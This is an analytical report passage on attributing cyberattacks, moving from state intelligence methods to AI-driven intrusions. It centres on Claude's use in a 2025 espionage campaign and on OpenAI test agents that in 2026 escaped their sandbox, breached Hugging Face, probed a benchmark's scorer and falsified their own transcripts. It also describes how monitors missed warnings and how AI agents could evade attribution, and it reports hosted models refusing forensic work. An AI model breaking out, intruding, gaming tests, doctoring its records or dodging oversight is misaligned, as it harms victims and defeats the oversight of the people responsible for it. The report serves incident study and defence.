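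The list was secret, so it did not help the other victims. CrySyS Lab matched one entry to Dark Hotel, a group believed to be South Korean, and concluded that the NSA may have known about some of the group's tools in 2011, about three years before security companies did. Another entry was a file called fast16. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* covers the first public explanation of what the program did, which the security company SentinelOne published in 2026, about nine years after the file's name became public. The program dates from 2005 and spread between machines on a site by trying weak passwords, unless it found certain security products. It introduced small errors into precise engineering calculations. SentinelOne found evidence that the United States may have built it. The note beside the entry, which OffSeq's *fast16* quotes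 as "Nothing to see here – carry on", fits that reading.

### The Dutch inside Cozy Bear's network

The AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service, entered the computers of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported the operation, citing six American and Dutch sources, according to The Moscow Times. AP says that the AIVD broke in in mid-2014 and watched for at least a year, and that the responsible minister declined to discuss the report.

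The hackers, a team of about ten, worked in a university building near Red Square. The Dutch also gained access to a security camera there and photographed the people who came and went. IBTimes UK's *Dutch intelligence agency spied on and took photos of Russia-linked Cozy Bear* reports that they compared the pictures with those of known Russian spies. Cluley's *How Dutch intelligence spied on the Russian hackers attacking the DNC* quotes *de Volkskrant*'s conclusion that the photographs led the AIVD to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Investigators rarely get evidence that connects an intrusion to named people at a known address.

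This access also gave much earlier warning than victims usually get. In November 2014 the AIVD told the Americans that Cozy Bear had obtained logins and email from State Department employees, and Boing Boing (2018) reports that US agencies shut the attack down within 24 hours. The AIVD had lost its access by January 2018. Smith attributed the SolarWinds operation to the same Russian service, and no government is known to have warned of it in advance.

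### Intercepted links, human sources and allies

Breaking into an attacker's network is a crime for almost anyone except a state service acting under its own country's law. State services also have other methods that victims and security companies lack or can only partly use.

Passive collection means copying the traffic on a network link without sending anything. An intelligence service gains access to a fibre, often at a carrier's building or where an undersea cable comes ashore, diverts part of the light to its own equipment and filters the copy for addresses or patterns of interest. The intruder cannot detect this from the traffic. A service that keeps records of past connections can also search them later. After FireEye published SUNBURST's indicators, for example, anyone with old records could look for earlier contact with the same servers. A relay chain makes connections much harder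 to trace because each hijacked router forwards the data under its own address, so an analyst needs copies from several links and has to match the streams by timing and volume.

Access to the attackers' infrastructure can mean access to a server or relay that their traffic passes through, as well as to their office. One such server may show which victims connect to it, which tools the attackers use and what they have already taken, information that no victim could assemble alone.

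Human sources are people with inside knowledge who talk to the service, such as employees, contractors or defectors. They can explain who ordered an operation and why, information that traffic records rarely contain. They take a long time to recruit and may be mistaken or lying.

Allied services divide intelligence collection among themselves. Guerrero-Saade (2019) explains in *King of the Hill* that each can collect in the regions where it has languages and contacts, then exchange the results. The Dutch warning to the Americans went through the NSA's liaison officer in The Hague. Allies may also agree to use one set of hacking tools for a given region, which helps them avoid colliding on the same machine. Guerrero-Saade therefore cautions against attributing a cluster of similar intrusions to a single country.

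### Taps and hardware implants

Intelligence services collect some data with physical devices. A tap copies the signal from a cable. A hardware implant is a small circuit added to a keyboard, a plug or a circuit board, where it records data or gives an outsider a way in, sometimes by radio. Neither necessarily appears among the machine's programs, so security software may miss both. Inspectors compare the equipment with an untouched sample by eye, weight or X-ray. They also scan the room for radio signals, though a scan misses a device that isn't transmitting at the time. To check an optical fibre, they send pulses of light through it and measure the reflections, which can reveal where light is escaping.

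In 1984, after a tip from an ally, the NSA shipped equipment home from the American embassy in Moscow and X-rayed it. The agency found 16 electric typewriters containing Soviet devices that recorded what the typists wrote. The earliest device had been in use since 1976.

An AI agent cannot open a device's case or splice a cable. It would have to hire, deceive or bribe a person to do it, which would leave a payment, a delivery record, perhaps a camera image, and a witness. It can more easily change a router's settings or firmware so that the router sends copies of traffic elsewhere. This achieves much of what a tap does without anyone entering the building. Defenders can look for such changes by comparing the firmware and settings with known good copies.

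### The same methods against an AI operator

If a state or a company runs the agents, most of these methods keep working, because there are still offices, payrolls and people who talk. An AI system that no person directs is a harder case, because nobody walks past the camera and an intelligence service has no one on the team to recruit. Some people may still deal with the system, such as those who rent it computers or take its payments, but they may know only a customer's name.

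FireEye's alert does not depend on human habits. An AI agent may also have to register a device to keep using a stolen account, and the account's real owner can still say that they did not register it. The search that found SUNBURST does not depend on human habits either, because code in an update can be found regardless of who or what wrote it. Carriers and passive collectors record connections in the same way for people and programs. However, an agent could rebuild its relay chains at least as quickly as Volt Typhoon does, and could continue without tiring.

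The times when intruders are active are weaker evidence, because an AI agent could follow any timetable, including that of the SolarWinds intruders, who came for a few hours and then stayed away for days. The scale of an operation also becomes less informative. Microsoft's figure of 1,000 engineers pointed towards a state because few others can employ so many, but a much smaller group could do the same amount of work with enough AI agents.

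The Territorial Dispute scripts worked because hacking groups reused file names, pieces of code and changes to system settings from one victim to the next. An agent that writes new code each time can avoid reusing names and code, but it has less freedom in changing system settings, because an operating system offers a limited number of ways to restart a program after a reboot. Many agents may also share a harness or a model and therefore make similar choices, though a signature based on those choices would identify the software but not its operator. Human groups are not much easier to tell apart by behaviour. *Advanced Persistent Threats Attribution* (Saha, 2025) found that most of them lack distinct behavioural signatures. Their methods are also changing. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) says that China-aligned groups used generative AI to build malware and improve exploits in the first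 half of 2026.

Intercepted conversations might become more useful, because AI agents on separate machines have to send each other messages, while human spies can agree on a plan in a room with no microphone. Encryption would hide the agents' messages on the network, so an intelligence service would do best to read them on a machine where the harness runs, much as the Dutch read Cozy Bear's. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider may already hold the same text. If an agent moved to new machines every few hours, the service would have to break in again each time, whereas the Dutch could watch one office for a year or more.

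An intelligence service that finds implants may keep the discovery secret. The NSA apparently did so with Dark Hotel, which suggests that a government could find an AI system's implants on foreign machines, add them to a secret list, and not tell the machines' owners.

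## The 2025 espionage campaign found by an AI company in its own logs

A company that hosts an AI model already has the instructions its customers give the model, including customers who are spies, whereas the Dutch service had to break into a university network to watch Cozy Bear. In mid-September 2025, staff at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run code on its own. They concluded that a Chinese state group was using it to spy on roughly 30 organisations, and labelled the group GTG-1002. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November.

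### What the operators did and what Claude did

The group built a harness around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the harness divided the work into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude and kept track of the results. The copies ran ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

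Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators decided when to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says they made perhaps four to six decisions per intrusion campaign. The full report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and, once an operator had approved it, used it to get in. This took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied the password hashes, created an account for later access and sorted the data by intelligence value. This took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes.

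In these examples, the operator's share is about 3 to 5% of the total time if the longer machine times go with the longer human ones. But the estimate of 80 to 90% covers only the running of the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the harness and that this was the hardest part. Klein thinks the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

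At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's post first gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day. Some commentary still gives the wrong figure, including Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an analysis for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. As with the ARTEX agents, even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing but not for an ordinary script, so Anthropic goes too far in claiming that the tempo alone proves the model was working autonomously. Anthropic's better evidence is that Claude took in large amounts of data and produced little text. This suggests that it was sorting stolen files, since a model advising a person would have written much more.

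### Provider-side detection, step by step

In provider-side detection, the company hosting a model searches its own records for signs of abuse. It starts with automatic checks of what customers send and what the model returns. Anthropic uses both classifiers and YARA rules for this. A classifier is a program, often a small model itself, that has learned from examples to separate suspicious text from harmless text, so it can recognise a suspicious request even if nobody has worded it that way before. YARA rules are patterns that analysts write to recognise known pieces of malicious code, which makes them signatures in the sense used earlier.

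Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, described the detection to Congress in December 2025. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), one of the company's detection systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity, but Graham did not say which one.

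The base-rate problem applies to these alerts too, since presumably far more security testers than spies ask for the same scans and exploits. Investigators next link accounts. GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts, each handling different parts of the attacks on different targets, and connected through a network that hid the operators' locations. A provider can link accounts that share a payment method, a network address, a block of instructions or a target. Anthropic did not publish which of these exposed the group.

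Investigators then compare the activity over time, since, as Irregular argued, only the sequence of tasks looked like an attack. Anthropic likewise says it detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) supports this by comparing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. The median account used 16, and several accounts that the paper rates as low-risk used more than 30, so a count of techniques would not have singled the group out. The paper nevertheless gives GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, 100, because the group's harness chained the techniques together and let Claude choose many of the steps. The score is the paper's own and rises with the model's contribution to the harm, so an attacker who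 delegates this much will score high almost by definition. Lateral movement is a more concrete marker. Only 54 of the accounts used Claude for it, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

Once investigators are confident enough to act, they have to decide when, because banning an account stops its agents but also warns the operators and ends the investigators' view of what they are doing. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over ten days, while it worked out the extent of the campaign, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. A ban does not remove what the agents have left in victims' networks. In the database example, Claude had created an account for later access, and Anthropic saw evidence that the operators had passed their access to other teams. Only the victims could close those accounts, so the notifications probably did more than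 the bans to end the intrusions.

Anthropic's detection time of two weeks compares well with the median of 122 days that Mandiant found for espionage, but Mandiant counts from the intruder's entry into a victim's network, while Anthropic counts from the first attack it could confirm in its own records. Two weeks is still a long time, because an agent can get from a first scan to a working break-in within four hours. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the group had hidden its connections, split the attack into harmless-looking parts and passed it off as legitimate security testing.

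Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since been developing signals to detect long chains of autonomous steps, and that safeguards on its most capable models now block some requests as they arrive, such as those for mass data theft. Security professionals can apply for verified access, which should also reduce false alarms.

### What the provider saw and the victims could not

Anthropic could read the operators' instructions, including the names of the targets and the cover story, and the running notes that Claude kept on each attack. The notes listed the services Claude had found, the credentials it had collected and the data it had extracted. The operators used the notes to resume work after a break or hand it to a colleague. From the instructions and notes, an investigator can learn what the operators planned and how far the operation had progressed. FireEye's staff had no such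 record in 2020 and spent thousands of hours working out how the intruders had entered.

The research and the writing of exploits took place inside the AI company's systems, where the victims' security teams could not see them. Lee argues that this was true of the opening stages of the attack as a whole, but the scans had to reach the targets' own servers, where ordinary tools could record them. A victim could hardly have learned from those records that the same operators were scanning some 30 organisations at once, or what they meant to take.

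Anthropic's view is also incomplete, because it sees only how Claude is used and learns about a victim's network only from the results that the attackers' tools send back to Claude.

Even those records can mislead, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which slowed them down, and Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The false claims also make investigation harder. The notes may list a password as stolen when the agent never obtained it, and a provider that relied on them could notify an organisation of a breach that never happened. Anthropic therefore had to confirm the successful intrusions separately. An invented password might help a victim notice the attack, because trying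 it produces a failed login, but failed logins are so common that few people would investigate one.

### The dispute over the evidence

The report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained in CyberScoop that it gave defenders nothing to act on and that the techniques were standard and already detectable. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling it "a marketing stunt". According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by the report that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun meant that AI companies wanted rules that would suit themselves.

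Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks the AI had actually accelerated, how often it had invented results or how often people had to step in. This criticism seems the most serious because the report's central claim is about autonomy, and nobody outside the company can recalculate the 80 to 90% figure without the prompts and logs.

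Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, and did not want to release them publicly. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing helps recipients search their own records, but leaves out victims without such an agreement. Publishing file signatures would have helped little, because the group used the same open-source tools as legitimate testers. The addresses it connected from and the names of the accounts it created would have been more useful, at least for a while.

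The attribution to China is equally hard to check. Anthropic has "high confidence" in it, and Klein and Graham gave some of the reasons. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets were ones that China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, broke for lunch, and took weekends and a Chinese holiday off. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not disclose. Anthropic could identify the operators' own working hours because a provider can separate their messages from the agents' activity, which a victim cannot easily do. But operators can fake a work schedule, and neither man named the holiday, so outsiders cannot compare it with the dates of the campaign. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it.

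Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could build something in-house. She suggested in CyberScoop that the group wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation, which Graham thought likely, is that the group chose Claude for its ability to write code and act on its own. Neither offered direct evidence of the group's motives.

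Anthropic has an interest in the case, since it sells Claude to defenders, and Graham used the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But the report embarrassed the company, which had to admit that spies had used Claude to break into several organisations and that Claude had made up results. It seems likely that the campaign took place and that Claude did much of the work. A provider's logs are about the best possible evidence that an intruder used a particular model, but they are weaker evidence of who typed the instructions. Outsiders have little basis for judging the attribution to China.

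The later study by Guru and colleagues adds detail, but it comes from the same company and anonymises the accounts. Anthropic has since become more open about other cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage operation. It links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for Cozy Bear, and notes that Microsoft had independently described one of their methods in July. According to an AP story carried by WDBO, the report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. Outsiders can check much more of that account, but it covers only activity from December 2025 onwards, so it does not settle the argument about GTG-1002.

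### Attackers who do not need a provider

The September report also describes criminals who stole AI access keys from an organisation's software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack others. When attackers use a stolen key, the AI provider still has the instructions they sent.

If the attackers run the model on their own computers, no provider has a record of what they did with it. The North Korean group Kimsuky has installed models locally, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). Graham warned Congress that if China could train equally capable models of its own, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." That is true of the AI companies, but victims, network carriers and intelligence services would still have the kinds of evidence that exposed earlier intruders. None of them would have the operators' instructions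 or the agent's notes. The same would apply to an AI system that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control.

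## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A large group of AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the network of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Both companies investigated. Hugging Face had traces of the intruder on its servers but did not know where it came from, while OpenAI had the agents' own records but did not know that they had broken into another company's network. The two companies compared their evidence on July 20, 2026, nine days after the agents first read files on Hugging Face's servers.

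The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks from a group led by researchers at UC Berkeley. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to write an attack that works. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards used in its commercial products. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they found flaws in an internal server and got out on July 8. Many of them faced tasks that may have no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for other ways to pass, which led them to Hugging Face because it might host material about the test.

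The table's daily counts of the agents' actions come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze of what Hugging Face later recovered. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's report.

| Date (UTC) | Recovered actions | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | The agents take over a machine outside OpenAI and work from there |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | They find 14 leaked Hugging Face user credentials |
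| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | They read files on Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and run commands there from 16:07 |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | They use stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's network |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Hugging Face cuts off their network access; their last action is at 14:14 |
| Thursday, July 16 | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| Friday, July 17 | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
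| Sunday, July 19 | | An alert leads OpenAI to examine its own agents |
| Monday, July 20 | | The two companies find that their evidence matches |
| Tuesday, July 21 | | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

The agents got in by uploading datasets that made Hugging Face's processing machines reveal internal files and, later, run commands. The uploads themselves were not unusual, because Hugging Face constantly processes files from strangers. The agents then collected cloud credentials and used them on other machines, which was more conspicuous because converting datasets does not ordinarily require either step.

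Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that the company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security alerts. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by correlating several of these signals, a method that works for the base-rate reason given earlier. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis for a security firm, identifies two of the sources as software that watches what programs do as they run and a central system that collects logs from across the company.

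The large number of attempts probably made the intrusion easier to detect. Most of the agents' actions failed, but a refused request often leaves a log entry, as a successful one does. The failures also made it harder to tell what the agents had achieved. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that staff had to correlate thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. Hatagale counted only 56 actions that sent data out, about 0.3% of the total.

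Hugging Face's response was slow, and the two summaries disagree about why. According to noze, the security systems produced signals but never combined them during the attack. Hatagale writes that the systems did combine them, but did not raise the alert's priority or page the staff on call. Hatagale's version fits the company's disclosure better. The company credits correlation of the signals with the discovery, and the repairs it lists include new alerting that "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". A correct alert seems to have waited at low priority over a weekend.

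The delay mattered because the agents worked quickly. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, and noze reports that by 22:43 they had a credential that gave administrator access to several groups of servers. OpenAI says it took them just under 13 hours to also gain control of the underlying machines in more than one group. The last recorded action came about 46 hours after the first command. That response was fast compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days, but it took several times longer than the agents needed to gain that control.

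### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

On July 27, Hugging Face published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary describes about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters of related actions. Schneier (2026) quotes the summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's accompanying replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613, matching the sum of the daily counts in the table.

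Hugging Face could not have recovered all this from its own servers. The agents worked from a machine at Modal, a cloud company, where a customer had left a code-testing service open to anyone. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. Staff then matched the commands in those logs to records from their own systems. Of the 17,613 actions, 4,914 (28%) date from July 9 and 10, before the agents entered Hugging Face. Most victims could not expect to obtain such a record, because it is usually on someone else's machine.

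Reading so many actions by hand was impractical, so the company used language models for much of the analysis. The models rebuilt the sequence of events, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

The agents had encoded much of the data they moved, and according to noze, a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. The analysts found the rest by using the key to the encoding, which the agents had also left in the logs. Most of the secrets were access tokens. A company that relied on the plain search could have left the undiscovered secrets valid, unless it replaced all its credentials as a precaution, as Hugging Face began to do.

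### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models that run on their providers' servers. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, exploit code and command-and-control data, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials in it inside the company.

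The refusals are a drawback of the safeguards, but a provider probably could not avoid them by looking at the text alone. The spies who used Claude in 2025 said that they were doing legitimate security testing. A model that trusts anyone who claims to be investigating a break-in would trust them too, because an investigator and an attacker may submit exactly the same code. The provider therefore has to know who the customer is. Anthropic addresses this by offering verified access for security professionals, but a company has to apply for it, and a victim may realise that it needs this access only in the middle of an attack.

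Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and test a capable model before an incident and have it ready on their own infrastructure. The company added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Its advice suits organisations with the hardware and staff to run a large model, and smaller ones would need someone to run it for them. Attackers can download the same open-weight models whether or not defenders use them.

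The developer of the model used in the intrusion had switched off the model's safeguards for a test. In its July 16 statement, Hugging Face wrongly suggested that the attacker had either tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none. It also contrasted its own difficulties with the freedom of the attacker, who was bound by no usage policy.

### An AI agent, but which one?

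Hugging Face was confident from the start that an AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. It had seen many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and command and control that kept moving between public services. The software also seemed to be built on a harness for security research. But in its July 16 statement, Hugging Face said it still did not know which model was used. On July 20, the day before OpenAI came forward, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported Hugging Face's conclusion that an autonomous agent was responsible.

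A victim's logs are poor evidence for naming a model, because different models in the same harness may issue very similar commands. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent" in the singular, even in its longer account, but hundreds of agents had taken part, driven by two different models. The commands did not necessarily show where one agent stopped and the next began.

The logs contained some evidence about intentions. Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers who wrote the timeline, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent the cloud service a request that could have destroyed something, they set an option that only simulates the result. A spy quietly mapping a network might do the same, so this does not point to a test. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, an older benchmark of the same kind. Few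 thieves would want the answers to a benchmark for AI agents, so the choice of data was better evidence of a test.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report describes four occasions when the company's staff or monitoring tools detected the agents misbehaving. The earliest was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began exchanging messages the same way. By May 26 agents had also reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the unauthorised access. This was the most useful observation anyone made before July, but OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the improvised message board or understand the significance of the agents'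 communication. There was also no known victim to connect the activity with. The agents did use leaked Hugging Face credentials on May 26, but in unrelated work, and OpenAI has found no link with the July intrusion.

On June 27, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines to see which services they offer. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were exchanging messages through the internal server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasoning, but a test of hacking ability is bound to produce some activity that looks like hacking, so the real alarm may have seemed harmless. The day before the alert, agents had made themselves administrators of the server, and they kept that access for another week.

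Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down. When staff restored it the next day, after a further alert, they found an unauthorised account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. On July 6 they reported the flaw to the software's maker. After repairing the server, OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on July 7 and gave agents the same kind of task. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet by another route. Staff had dealt with the flaw the agents had used, but had not considered seriously enough whether they would look for another.

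OpenAI reports no alert about the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening. Its staff learned of it from the news, and on July 17 they wrote to Hugging Face to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover its role came on July 19, when a monitoring tool detected unusual requests about identities and permissions from accounts connected with the internal server. At first the alert had no visible connection with Hugging Face, because it concerned new activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which according to OpenAI had played no part in the earlier intrusion. If the agents had stopped on July 13, this alert would not have occurred, and OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face or the FBI.

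The July 5 discovery and the alerts of June 27 and July 19 all fell on weekends, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing for its decisions. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI struggled to monitor many fast-moving tests at once. A spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

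In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely concedes this, acknowledging that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

OpenAI now has software that reads its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and looks for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the software would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it is easier to catch an incident one has already studied, and OpenAI does not say how often the software raises false alarms. The new rule for responding to alerts may matter as much as the software. On June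 27, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### How the two investigations met

After the July 19 alert, OpenAI's security staff traced the agents from the internal server to an outside software storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had kept tools and stolen data there in one customer's account. The account's owner was also a victim, because the agents had found the password in a public archive. OpenAI preserved the files, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

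OpenAI reported the stolen keys to Hugging Face as a courtesy. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, and OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents had probably stolen the keys. Willison, a programmer who built a timeline from OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

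OpenAI's report says only that the matching credentials made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The match did not prove it, because leaked keys can circulate among many intruders, and the agents themselves had started with keys that anyone could find online. Hugging Face then reported that its evidence also contained the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (the network name) of the OpenAI server that the agents had taken over. A second intruder might have found the account's leaked password, but an unrelated intruder is far less likely to have used the same account, stolen the same credentials and left the name of OpenAI's server behind, all in the same few days.

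Accounts differ on when the companies first spoke. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other sources told Reuters that it was on or around July 20, but OpenAI mentions its enquiry of July 17. Both can be true if Wolf meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility. In that case, the companies had been in contact for about three days without either realising that they had evidence about the same incident.

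With both sets of records, investigators could follow one action from the agent's reasoning to its effect on the victim's server. However, the records do not fully agree. In noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the agents ran commands with full rights on the Modal customer's machine from 04:01 UTC on July 9, while OpenAI gives 11:34 as the first confirmed time. OpenAI may have set a stricter standard for confirming access, or lacked the earliest records.

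OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards for the test, played a smaller part. Only OpenAI, as the operator, could attribute the intrusion in this much detail. Forlini reports that OpenAI found the agents had also entered four accounts on four public services run by other companies, and promised to notify the services' owners.

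### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on July 8. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

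METR describes a fairly organised group. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. One agent took on coordinating the others and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. By the afternoon of July 11, nearly all the agents then using the board were working on Hugging Face. Their messages were unusually good evidence and were stored on a server that OpenAI itself ran, but nobody responsible for security was reading them at the time.

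The messages also changed the explanation of the motive. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers online. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. In their written reasoning, they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained an answer honestly. METR therefore thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR was better placed to judge the motive because its reviewers could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents took.

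Because of the same assumption, some agents tried to alter the transcripts of their own work. METR reports that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsifications, though all the ones it saw were small. That would be roughly 90 of the approximately 1,300 transcripts in the main set. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements may concern different copies of the records, but METR's finding still means that investigators cannot assume an agent's transcript is accurate. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents meant to deceive human reviewers, and the agents discussed the attempts openly in their reasoning. Investigators can also check a transcript against records the agent never had access to, such as the victim's own logs.

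The review had considerable limits. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI arranged the third because they had pointed out gaps in the data. They concentrated on July 7 to 13. The review did not cover the earlier events in training, the later activity against OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the incident, so it cannot confirm OpenAI's explanation of the missed warnings. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small share of the relevant messages and activity was missing from their data.

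OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The reviewers acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their figures for the number of agents are probably the best available, but no one can recalculate them without OpenAI's cooperation.

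### If OpenAI had kept silent

After OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face about the stolen credentials, OpenAI could hide little about its role, because Hugging Face could compare the credentials with its own evidence. To keep its role secret, OpenAI would have had to say nothing about the credentials, leaving Hugging Face exposed.

Hugging Face would still have had the staging account, the name of OpenAI's server and the intruder's odd choice of five benchmark datasets as evidence. Together they suggest an AI developer's test, and OpenAI would have been an obvious company to ask. But a server named in an intruder's records can belong to another victim. The Modal customer and the owner of the staging account were both innocent, and OpenAI could have claimed that someone had broken into its server too.

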